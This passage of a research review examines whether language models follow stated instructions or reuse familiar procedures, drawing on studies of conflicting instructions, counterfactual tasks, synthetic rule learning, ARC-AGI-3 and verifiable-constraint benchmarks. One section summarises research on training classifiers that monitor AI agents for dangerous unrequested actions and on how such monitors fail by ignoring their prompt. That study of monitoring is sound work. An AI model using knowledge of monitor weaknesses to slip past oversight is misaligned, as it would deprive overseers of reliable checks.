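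A request for a wrong answer may be familiar to the model, since some training collections, such as that of Mishra and colleagues, include tasks that ask for one. The largest model's results therefore rule out only a simple nearby-task account, in which the input alone triggers the usual procedure. The model could still be using the instruction to choose among several practised procedures, one of which is giving a wrong option.

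### Adding a step to a familiar answer

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tests instructions that require a model to find the usual answer and then change it. It takes questions from five benchmarks and applies 13 types of instruction, such as printing the correct option backwards, adding one to it if it is a number, or sorting the incorrect options. The baseline is the model's score when it only has to give the label of the correct option.

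All the models lost accuracy with the extra instructions. GPT-4o scored 81% on the baseline and lost an average of 36.2% of that score. Llama-3.1-405B lost 41.0%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 90.5%. Larger models in the same family usually lost less, even when their baselines were similar. For example, Qwen2.5's 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions scored 75% and 81% on the baseline but lost 52.8% and 37.3% of those scores.

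Some of these losses have causes other than failure to follow instructions. A model processes tokens, not single letters, so it may make mistakes when reversing a phrase even if it is following the instruction. The scoring also requires an almost exact match. Murthy and colleagues tried to separate the causes by listing likely errors for each instruction. Giving the right option without changing it as instructed counts as an instruction error, while correctly changing the wrong option counts as a knowledge error. This method classified about 80% of errors. The strongest models made relatively few knowledge errors but still many instruction errors.

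The more revealing tests used instructions that should have had no effect. If the instruction is to add one to a numeric answer and the answer is a word, the model only has to print the word. Accuracy still fell by 5% to 20% in models of every size, compared with simply printing the correct answer. A lack of skill at the extra operation cannot explain the loss, because the model didn't have to perform it. The instruction evidently influenced the output, but not in the way its condition required. This is a problem for both accounts in their simplest forms, since a model that ignored the instruction would have done better.

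### Swapped label names

Another way to create a conflict is to redefine the labels. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, used nine two-label datasets, including three for NLI and three for sentiment. For a positive review, the model was instructed to write "positive" in the natural version, an unrelated word such as "foo" or "bar" in the neutral version, and "negative" in the flipped version.

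The strongest models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, did almost as well with neutral labels as with natural ones. This is good evidence that they used the instruction, because nothing else in the prompt gave the meaning of "foo". Webson and Pavlick's instructions had not explained what their "cat" and "dog" labels meant.

With the original label names flipped, both models averaged about 50%, but this average combined very different results. Accuracy on the film reviews of SST-2 barely changed, rising one point for ChatGPT and falling five for GPT-4. On SICK, an NLI dataset, it fell by 96 and 99 points, respectively. A model that was confused by the instruction and guessing would have scored about 50% on SICK. The 99-point fall means that GPT-4 failed to follow the instruction almost every time and gave the usual label instead.

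GPT-4 therefore followed the same kind of instruction almost perfectly on one task and almost never on another. Li and colleagues suggest that NLI takes more reasoning than sentiment classification, which leaves less capacity for swapping the labels. Consistent with this, asking the models to think step by step improved accuracy a lot on NLI but hardly at all on sentiment. Even then, the averages remained 16.8 points below the natural version for ChatGPT and 24.3 points below for GPT-4. Task difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because on paraphrase detection ChatGPT handled flipped labels on QQP but not on MRPC, while GPT-4 handled both.

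Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, both tuned on large collections of research datasets, scored well below 50% on average in the flipped version. OPT-IML did worse at 30 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion. Extensive tuning on the usual labels could have produced these results, as the nearby-task account would predict, but the models also differ from GPT-4 in size and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that tuning.

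The difficulty also depended on the kind of label. For the largest model in each family, swapping "1" and "0" was easiest, swapping "yes" and "no" was harder, and swapping the original label names was hardest. A word such as "contradiction" already has a meaning that applies to the pair of sentences, so the instruction has to override that meaning as well as the habit of using the word.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

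Wrong answers and swapped labels change what the model should do with the usual answer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, instead changed a rule that determines the answer. They treat a task as a function

f_w : X → Y,

where *w* is the set of conditions under which an input in *X* leads to an output in *Y*. In ordinary addition, *w* includes the assumption that numbers are in base 10. A counterfactual version keeps the task but replaces *w* with less common conditions, such as base 9.

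*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) uses the sum 75 + 48 as an example. In base 9, 5 + 8 makes thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so the 4 goes in the last place and the 1 carries over. Then 7 + 4 + 1 makes twelve nines, written 13, and the answer is 134. Someone who added in base 10 out of habit would write 123.

A low score on such a task might mean only that the model did not understand the changed rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler comprehension check to each task. For addition, they asked for the next whole number in the given base, and for chess, they asked where the relocated pieces start. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent on five of their tasks. The prompts for the main questions asked it to think step by step.

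| Task | Changed rule | Ordinary | Changed | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a Python program returns | list positions count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Giving the coordinates of three objects | compass directions rotated by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
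| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | premises violate common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

GPT-4 could state the new starting squares without error, but it did barely better than chance when judging whether openings that depended on them were legal. This shows that a model can understand a changed condition when asked about it directly and still fail to apply it in a longer procedure. Performance dropped least on deduction, the task most like NLI, though that test had only 81 items.

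Common alternatives were easier than rare ones. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both widely used in computing, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Difficulty alone would not predict this, since base 16 has more unfamiliar digits than base 11. The pattern fits the nearby-task account if pretraining counts as practice.

A single solved example raised the base-8 score to 97.3%, and 16 raised the base-9 score to 88.4%. The model could therefore do most of the necessary arithmetic, but the instruction had not been enough to make it do so. This is better evidence on whether models pursue a stated aim than the low score itself.

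The results are less decisive than those from a direct conflict, because the accuracy figures don't show whether the wrong answers were the ones the usual rule would give. A wrong sum in base 9 may be the base-10 answer or a carrying error. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a changed rule may make a task harder and may be less novel than it appears. Across models and versions of a task, higher ordinary scores usually went with higher counterfactual scores. The researchers conclude that the models combined some general skill with procedures tied to the usual conditions.

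### What newer models score

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and some newer models are much better at giving wrong answers on purpose. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of easy questions and told them to answer a certain number correctly and the rest incorrectly. A language model judged the replies. The table shows percentage scores on the English and Chinese versions of the same items.

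| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.91 | 93.19 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 90.32 | 97.49 |
| GPT-5 | 75.27 | 77.78 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 58.42 | 94.62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.82 | 26.88 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 21.86 | 20.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.00 | 26.16 |

Thinking changed Qwen3-235B's score substantially, but so did language, with a 36-point gap between two versions of the same items. The scores don't measure how often a model failed to override its habit of answering correctly, because a model that deliberately gave six wrong answers when asked for five would also fail the item. DeepSeek-V3.1's score of zero therefore doesn't mean that it answered every question correctly.

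Thinking can also make a model more likely to fall back on a familiar solution. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered competition maths problems and well-known puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. One was the rabbit problem that normally leads to the Fibonacci sequence, but with permanently infertile rabbits. A reasoning model changed "permanently" to "temporarily" and solved the original puzzle.

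With thinking on, Qwen3-32B scored 72.79% on original problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, and 29.60% on the altered ones. With thinking off, it scored 43.38% on the altered problems. On the puzzles, it scored 37.19% with thinking on and 67.66% with it off. A language model judged that the thinking version had noticed the changed condition in 96% of its puzzle attempts. Most of the other reasoning models also did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts.

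The two studies' results might differ because of where the unusual request appears. In *Inverse IFEval*, giving wrong answers is the main request, and thinking lets the model plan them. In the altered problems, the change is one detail of a familiar text, and a model that reasons at length has more opportunities to dismiss it as a typing error. Neither study tested this explanation. The altered AIME set also has only 34 problems, and the changes could have made some of them harder.

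*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar effect for premises that contradict known facts. Scores for two models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, fell from 74.80% to 41.20% and from 64.20% to 36.00%. According to the paper, the models recited known facts in their written reasoning instead of applying the new premise.

### How narrow training makes a model ignore its prompt

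The studies above tested finished models, so they can't show which part of the training produced the habit. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) created such a habit by training Qwen3 models to classify texts with a single-token answer to a question. They then changed the question or the texts.

Training transferred well to a related subject. A model trained only to judge whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack also got better at judging, from records of AI agents at work, whether an agent had done something dangerous that nobody requested. It gained 75% as much as a model trained on that second task. Other training tasks helped less, and the most similar one helped most. Adding cyberattack data also helped models that had some examples of the target task, and scores were still rising when there were 14 times as many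 cyberattack examples as target examples.

Rewording the question made no difference to performance, and neither did replacing "0" and "1" with "no" and "yes". This could be because the model understood the question or because it had stopped using it, and a further test suggests that it had partly stopped using it. Martin and Roger kept the cyberattack conversations and asked a completely different question, "Is the user French?" The trained model still said yes to the harmful requests, a failure they call sticking, although it had answered correctly before the training.

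They also found a failure they call overflowing, in which a model trained to flag only cyberattacks began to flag chemical harms and misinformation as well. In both cases, the model had inferred its task from the training examples instead of the prompt. Every training conversation came with the same question, so the training loss did not penalize this.

Sticking is strong evidence that training can produce the behaviour described by the nearby-task account, because the model lost an ability it had shown before. A good result on new data does not rule sticking out. It appeared only when familiar data came with an unfamiliar question, and the agent records were too different from the training conversations to trigger it. Standard benchmarks can miss it too. On IFEval, which tests verifiable constraints, a model scored 0.854 before the same kind of training and 0.856 after.

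General instruction data largely fixed both failures, with only a small drop in performance on the trained classification task. When Martin and Roger shuffled the classification and instruction data together, the long replies in the instruction data outweighed the single-token classification answers in the loss. Training on classification first and general instructions afterwards avoided this and helped the model keep what it had learned about classification.

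The repair suggests that varied instructions teach a model to follow the prompt when choosing what to do with an input. But the instruction data may also have worked partly by restoring each model's earlier behaviour, because the researchers had the original Qwen3 models write the replies to avoid teaching a new style. Those original models already answered the question about French users correctly. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with data that has replies from the same source but less varied instructions.

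## Artificial tasks whose similarity can be controlled

He and colleagues had to estimate the similarity of tasks with embeddings, and nobody outside Meta knows all of Llama-2's pretraining data. Artificial tasks avoid both problems. The experimenter generates every training task, can train a small model from scratch on these tasks alone, and decides in advance how the test tasks will differ. However, artificial tasks are much simpler than the requests people make of language models.

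### Rewriting a string by a stated rule

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) reduced an instruction to a rule, *x* → *y*, where *x* and *y* are strings of letters. The model receives *x*, *y* and a third string, *z*, and must write out *z* with the leftmost occurrence of *x* replaced by *y*.

Under the rule aa → bac, the model should turn caaba into cbacba by replacing "aa" with "bac" and copying the other letters. Each rule applies only to the first match, so under iss → art, mississippi becomes martissippi. The string canada contains no "iss", so the model should output it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues call this case a no-op.

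Sequences of such rules, known as Markov algorithms, can in principle carry out any computation. For the dispute about instructions, it matters more that the input does not reveal the task. An NLI item often does, but nothing about the string "caaba" suggests replacing "aa" with "bac". A model that applies unseen rules correctly must therefore be using the rule in its prompt.

However, an unseen rule differs from the training rules only in its two strings. The operation is always find and replace, so testing on an unseen rule is closer to testing on a new item than on a withheld task type. The test can show how much variety a model needs before it learns the operation itself instead of a collection of separate rules.

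### How many rules are enough?

Zhang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers (the type of network behind current language models) from scratch. They gave each model one million examples and varied only the number of rules. With 100 rules there were 10,000 examples of each, and with 100,000 rules there were ten. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples with rules absent from training.

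Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized to unseen ones, no matter how many examples of each rule they had, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change was abrupt, at around 400 rules. In natural-language data, by contrast, scores on withheld task types rose gradually with the number of tasks.

Some of that abruptness might come from the scoring, which could make a steady improvement look like a jump. If an output counts only when every letter is right, a model that gets each letter right 80% of the time produces a perfect 12-letter string about 7% of the time, and one at 98% does so about 78% of the time (assuming independent errors). This would not explain why models with few rules failed completely, though.

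Adding no-ops hardly moved the threshold, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the training data. Below the threshold, models copied every input unchanged. On a test that was half no-ops, such a model would score 50% without applying a rule, so the researchers scored no-ops separately from the other inputs.

Uneven training data reduced accuracy more when there were few rules. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once a few of them made up most of the examples, presumably because too few of the others appeared often enough for the model to learn from them. With 10,000 or more rules, accuracy hardly fell.

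The threshold also depended on the input strings. In another experiment, the pattern appeared between 1 and 20 times in the test strings, and the training strings used either a fixed count or a mixture of counts. The table gives the percentage accuracy on unseen rules.

| Occurrences in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 71 |
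| 10 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 88 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 84 |
| 20 | 0 | 7 | 28 | 73 |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0 | 62 | 94 | 94 |

The first row is a little unfair as a test, because a model can't learn from strings with a single occurrence which of several to replace. The rows for 10, 15 and 20 don't have this problem. The number of later occurrences should not affect a model that had learned to replace the leftmost one, so even the models that handled new rules had learned something narrower than the operation as a person would describe it.

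### Restricted kinds of rule

The experiments on restricted rules come closer to withholding a task type. Zhang and colleagues limited the strings in the training rules to one of three patterns: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), a repeated block (abcabc) or a block followed by its mirror image (abccbaabc). A number *k* sets how many times the pattern repeats, and higher values leave fewer possible rules. They trained on high values of *k* and tested on lower ones.

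Models trained on one pattern could apply unseen rules with the same *k*, but their accuracy at lower *k* was always zero. Training on both repeated letters and repeated blocks did not help, but adding the third pattern did, and the resulting models could also apply rules with no pattern. A follow-up, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, May 2024), reports that 500 rules were still too few in this three-pattern mixture, while 5,000 gave high accuracy.

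The number of training tasks is not enough to predict generalization. Models trained on thousands of rules of one kind learned a procedure that worked only for that kind, much as the nearby-task account predicts. Models trained on three kinds learned a procedure that worked beyond all three, although none of the training rules looked like the unrestricted test rules. It is less clear that the number of kinds mattered, because the papers report only one combination of two kinds, and the mirrored rules might explain the difference.

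### From letters to code and ordinary requests

Pretrained models can already replace strings, so Llama-2 7B was given a harder task. The prompt contains a sentence, a word to replace, a new word and a key. The model must encrypt the new word by shifting each letter along the alphabet by the key, then substitute the result into the sentence. If the rule is cat → dog and the key is 1, "the cat slept" becomes "the eph slept". After tuning on few distinct instructions, the model solved only the no-ops, where the word to replace isn't in the sentence. After tuning on more, it learned to replace and encrypt, which matches the pattern in the small models.

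A second follow-up, *ONLY-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), replaces letters with algebra. Given the rule a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) and an expression containing (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)², the model has to recognize that *a* stands for 2x + 5 and *b* for 3y − 6, which requires matching a structure rather than just copying a string. With the training set fixed at 50,000 examples, Mistral-7B became more accurate on unseen rules as the number of training rules grew.

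The results on real code are weaker. Zhang and colleagues tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 coding examples. Replacing 2,000 of these with general requests from Alpaca's training data raised the average on four coding tests from 64.2% to 67.2%, but replacing 5,000 left it at 64.5%. Most of the gain came from HumanEval and its stricter version. The HumanEval score rose from 62.2% to 68.3%, a gain of ten problems out of 164, while the score on MBPP, the other main test, fell from 75.7% to 75.4%. The researchers also identified the best mixture using the same tests whose scores they report. The experiment does not measure generalization to a withheld task type, because the model was both tuned and tested on coding.

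For a general-purpose model, replacing half of a set of 20,000 maths, code and logic problems with OpenOrca, a broad collection of requests, raised the score for following instructions from 25.3 to 43.9. Quadrupling the original data instead gave a score of 24.7. This comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity, because general requests also resemble the instruction-following test more closely than maths problems do. The artificial experiments were designed to separate those two explanations.

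### Picking a known task or solving a new one

Research on regression gives the distinction between reuse and generalization an exact form. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), a task is a list of weights **w**. Each example pairs a list of numbers **x** with a target

y = **w** · **x** + noise,

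where the noise has variance σ². The model sees several pairs from one task and predicts the next target. There is no instruction, so the results bear most directly on prompts with solved examples.

Training uses a fixed set of *M* tasks, **w**⁽¹⁾ to **w**⁽ᴹ⁾. A model that only picks among them would estimate the weights as

**ŵ** = Σᵢ pᵢ **w**⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − **w**⁽ⁱ⁾ · **x**ⱼ)² / 2σ²).

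The shares pᵢ add up to one, and the training task that best fits the examples gets the largest share. A model that solves new tasks would instead use ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data:

**ŵ** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀ**y**,

where X and **y** collect the examples in the prompt and I is the identity matrix. No training task appears in this formula.

Suppose, for example, that the training tasks are y = x and y = 3x, the new task is y = 2.5x, and σ² is 0.25. After four examples at x = 1, with targets of exactly 2.5, the first method estimates the weight at 3.00 and the second at 2.35. After 16 examples, the second has reached 2.46. The first is still at 3.00, because the added examples increase the probability it assigns to y = 3x.

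Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on tasks with eight weights and compared their predictions with both formulas. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first formula and was excellent on training tasks but poor on new ones. With more tasks it moved toward ridge regression, and it came close at a large but finite number of tasks. The effect of adding more examples of the same tasks reversed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Below this threshold, the extra examples made the model behave more like the first formula, and above it they made the model better at new tasks.

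Picking among the training tasks is the best possible strategy on those tasks, so a model that solves new tasks has, in a sense, not fully minimized its training loss. Raventós and colleagues found that weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, lowered the threshold, while more layers or wider ones raised it. A smaller transformer had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks. The extra capacity of larger models also made it easier to store individual tasks, which conflicts with the simple view that larger models generalize better because they have spare capacity.

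Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, draw the training tasks from several subspaces, which are sets of weight lists that vary only in certain directions. For example, some training tasks might depend only on the first number and others only on the second. A task that depends on both never occurs in training, but it lies in the span of the training tasks, meaning that scaling and adding training tasks can produce it. A task that depends on a third number lies outside the span.

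For a simplified one-layer model given enough examples, they prove that the error on any task inside the span falls to σ², the noise that nobody can predict. If the test subspace tilts out of the span by an angle θ, the error is

q sin²θ + σ²,

where *q* is the number of directions in the span. At 90° this is no better than always answering zero. Small GPT-2 models trained on the same data behaved similarly.

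Covering the span isn't enough for an ordinary transformer. Raventós and colleagues' model was still picking among its training tasks when it had 64 of them, and 64 random tasks almost certainly span all eight directions. The one-layer model cannot pick in that way, because its prediction is a linear function of the targets, and it also trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that a model needs enough tasks to stop picking and enough kinds of task to cover the parts of a new one. That would also explain the string experiments, although nobody has measured a span for letter patterns. It fits best with the position between the two accounts, which is that a model recombines familiar operations.

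### Leaving out one rule of arithmetic

In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) altered arithmetic in nine ways, such as exchanging "+" and "×", swapping two digits, or negating the result. They tuned Qwen2.5 7B on eight of the alterations and tested it on the remaining one. The prompts contained eight solved examples but did not state the rule, so the model had to infer it.

On most of the omitted rules, the tuned model did little better than Qwen's instruction-tuned version, and often did worse. Its accuracy was 25.5 points lower for swapped digits and 0.4 points higher for remainders after division. The exception was negated results, where its accuracy was 31.3 points higher. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized surface patterns and had not learned to infer a rule.

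That may be right, but eight rules is very few compared with the other experiments. The model also failed to learn some of the rules it was trained on. When the researchers trained on all nine, accuracy on new examples still fell by 21.4 points for swapped digits, so the failure on that rule when it was left out is weak evidence about transfer. They also tuned the base model but compared it with the instruction-tuned one, so part of each difference may come from the starting point.

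The results for untuned models are more informative about stated rules. Most of these models could apply an unfamiliar rule from a description more easily than they could work it out from examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% with the rule written out and no examples, against 47.3% with 512 examples and no rule. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 81.7% and 51.3%. About 20% of the answers are the same under ordinary arithmetic as under the unfamiliar rule. GPT-5 did slightly better with the examples than with the written rule.

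Familiar symbols made it harder to infer the operations from examples. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 96.4% after eight examples in which letters stood for the operations, but only 28.8% when the examples swapped the meanings of the usual operators. The mapping was about as complicated in both cases, so the usual meanings of symbols such as "+" must account for much of the loss, as the usual meanings of labels did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

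### From small models to large ones

The numbers in these studies should not be applied to large models, because the threshold changes with the variety of inputs, the width of the network and the strength of weight decay, and 1,000 find-and-replace rules are not equivalent to 1,000 datasets. The direction of the effects might carry over. More distinct tasks helped more than further examples of the same ones, and many tasks of a single kind were not enough. The experiments with Llama-2 and Mistral support the first finding for pretrained models, but the second has less support outside artificial data.

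Large models can also do badly on very simple artificial tasks. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. Every model for which they could locate a limit lost the exact count abruptly, at a median of 50 items and never beyond 627. Letting the models reason first did not change the median. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 with a different separator, though the stated task was the same. Like the string models that failed on extra occurrences, it had learned something more specific than the general counting procedure.

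Such models may still be able to do harder things. Dai and Fan explicitly do not claim that counting is necessary for long and complex work. A limit on an artificial task may apply only to that task, in both large and small models.

### Games without instructions

The best current evidence on how large models handle unfamiliar tasks comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. At each turn, the player sees one or more coloured 64 by 64 grids, the game state, progress through the levels and the available actions (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026). Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level. Only completed levels count towards the score, and a player earns less credit if it needs more actions than people did.

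ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, listed these scores in late November 2026.

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 100.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 5.81 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.82 |

Scores have risen remarkably fast, since GPT-5.6 was listed at 7.78% in July. Part of the rise comes from how the test handles memory. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), GPT-6.2's perfect score also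 required such a set-up.

With those features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the public competition leaderboard for a much smaller open system, which recorded confirmed and rejected hypotheses in files and did not train on the test games. Results like these are hard to explain if a model can only pick one practised procedure and run it, and easier if it combines practised skills such as exploring, keeping notes and searching for a plan. ARC Prize cautions that the games are narrower than real work because they are deterministic and have fixed goals.

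Yet the benchmark hardly tests whether a model follows a stated goal. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the absence of any stated goal or instructions as a central difficulty. Some research set-ups do supply a general goal. For example, the prompt in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tells the player to win, avoid losing and use few actions, but a player would assume these goals in any game. A high score shows that a model can discover an unstated goal. To learn whether it would pursue a stated one, researchers could keep the same games and ask for something other than winning, such as ending a level with a particular object in the corner.

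## Withheld output constraints checked by programs

Unlike ARC-AGI-3, which leaves the goal unstated, some benchmarks state a requirement exactly and use a program to check whether the output meets it. To withhold a task type, researchers need to control a model's tuning data or at least know what it contains, and the developers of most leading models no longer publish theirs. Nobody outside OpenAI could establish that GPT-4.1 was never tuned on NLI, for example. But researchers can still test a model on something new by inventing an unusual requirement for the answer to an ordinary request.

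A verifiable constraint is a requirement on an output that a program can check. For a constraint *c* and a response *y*, the program computes

v(c, y) = 1 if *y* satisfies *c*, and 0 otherwise.

A short program can check whether a response follows a familiar constraint, such as writing more than 400 words, or an unfamiliar one, such as using only words whose lengths are prime numbers. The check requires no reference answer or human judge.

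### IFEval

The first widely used test of this kind was IFEval, from 2023. It has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, according to *LIFT* (2026). The constraints come from 25 templates, and *SEIF* (2026) gives the example of including a keyword exactly three times. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that by mid-2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

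IFEval's templates are public, and some developers have trained models on them. Pyatkin and colleagues cite Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers generated tuning data with constraints from IFEval's list. A high IFEval score may therefore come from training on the same 25 kinds of constraint.

### IFBench

In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues published IFBench, which has 58 constraints that IFEval lacks. They collected some from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only constraints that a Python function could easily check. They attached most of these to user requests left out of the public release of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Annotators confirmed that each constraint made sense with its request. The final test has 300 prompts.

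Some of the constraints are simple, such as starting the response with a verb. Others are demanding, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. A few, such as repeating the request instead of answering it, resemble the conflicting instructions discussed earlier.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap between the scores isn't enough to show this, because IFBench's constraints are also harder. The researchers deliberately included challenging ones, and a person who had never seen either test would find it easier to write 400 words than to alternate syllable counts.

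A comparison of two versions of IFBench suggests that much of the difficulty is in carrying out the constraint rather than understanding it. In the second version, the prompt already includes an answer to the request, and the model only has to rewrite it to satisfy the constraint. A version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% on the usual test and 71.7% on the rewriting test. If the model had not understood the constraints, separating them from the request should not have helped so much. However, a model trained in the same way from the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored lower on the rewriting test (50.0%) than on the usual one (55.8%).

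### Reinforcement learning with a program as the judge

A checker can also supply the reward in training. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from Tülu 3's tuning data and added up to six constraints to each, avoiding contradictory combinations. The constraints came from IFEval and from IFTrain, a new set of 29 written for training. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses. The reward *r* for a response was a weighted sum of the checkers' results:

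r = Σᵢ wᵢ v(cᵢ, y).

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the others for the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes responses with a positive *A* more probable and those with a negative *A* less probable. If all 16 responses receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

The table gives scores in percent before and after this training. Pyatkin and colleagues could not test the base models beforehand because the models lacked a chat format.

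| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before its own reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

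All three instruction-tuned models gained at least as much on IFBench as on IFEval, although training included IFEval's constraints and none of IFBench's. IFEval left less room for improvement, but the gains on IFBench were still large. The base models did even better on IFBench, possibly because their prompt format told them to reason before answering.

How new the IFBench constraints were after this training is another matter. Several have close relatives in IFTrain, and one is practically identical.

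| IFTrain (training) | IFBench (test) |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
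| Repeat the request instead of answering it | The same, but change the request's first word |

The first two test constraints in the table belong to IFBench's "words" category, where Tülu's score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. That category also includes prime word lengths and alternating syllables, which are not obviously similar to any constraint in IFTrain. Because the score covers the whole category, we can't tell which constraints Tülu got better at following, so the result doesn't separate the two accounts.

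### Varying the training constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the number of constraints per training prompt. Training on up to five or six worked better than training on up to three, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. This is modest evidence that the model learned a general skill.

The researchers next trained on all of IFTrain plus 5 to 25 of IFEval's templates. Adding more templates raised the IFEval score but had less effect on IFBench. They still conclude that a larger and more varied set of constraints helps generalization. The result is limited support for this conclusion, because all the runs already included the 29 IFTrain constraints.

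Another experiment kept the constraint and changed only its numbers. For example, a model might train on "at most *N* sentences" with *N* between 20 and 40, then be tested with *N* between 1 and 20. Scores were consistently lower than when training and test used the same range. The model may have relied on the values it practised, since one that had learned what "at most" means should have coped with any number. The lower scores could also have arisen because nearly any ordinary answer has fewer than 20 sentences, so all 16 responses would earn the same reward in training and the model would learn little from the constraint. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

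The experiment most like withholding a task type removed a whole category of constraint from training. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing letter-case or format constraints barely changed it. Before this training, Tülu had already scored 82.9% on case and 94.2% on format, compared with 79.3% on keywords and 68.6% on length. It therefore needed little help with case and format, so the small effect of removing them is not strong evidence that the model learned them from the other categories.

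The researchers also compared GRPO with DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses, using the same prompts and checkers. When training started from Tülu, GRPO scored ten points higher than DPO on IFEval (89.65% to 79.67%) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6% to 29.3%), a difference of about four prompts. Most of GRPO's advantage was therefore on constraints the model had trained on.

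### Gains on constraint types absent from training

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, trained models on both constraints that a program can check and constraints that it cannot. Their 22,000 instructions average 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints concern matters such as style and content. A program checked length, format and keywords, while a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged the rest. The reward was the average of the two results.

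This training raised the IFEval score of Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% and that of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 59.9% to 75.6%. The Tülu 3 model came from an earlier stage than the one in the IFBench study. The training data contained length, keyword, format, content and style constraints. Scores rose on most of IFEval's constraint types, including types outside those five, but rose more on the types covered in training. Peng and colleagues interpret this as generalization to unseen constraint types.

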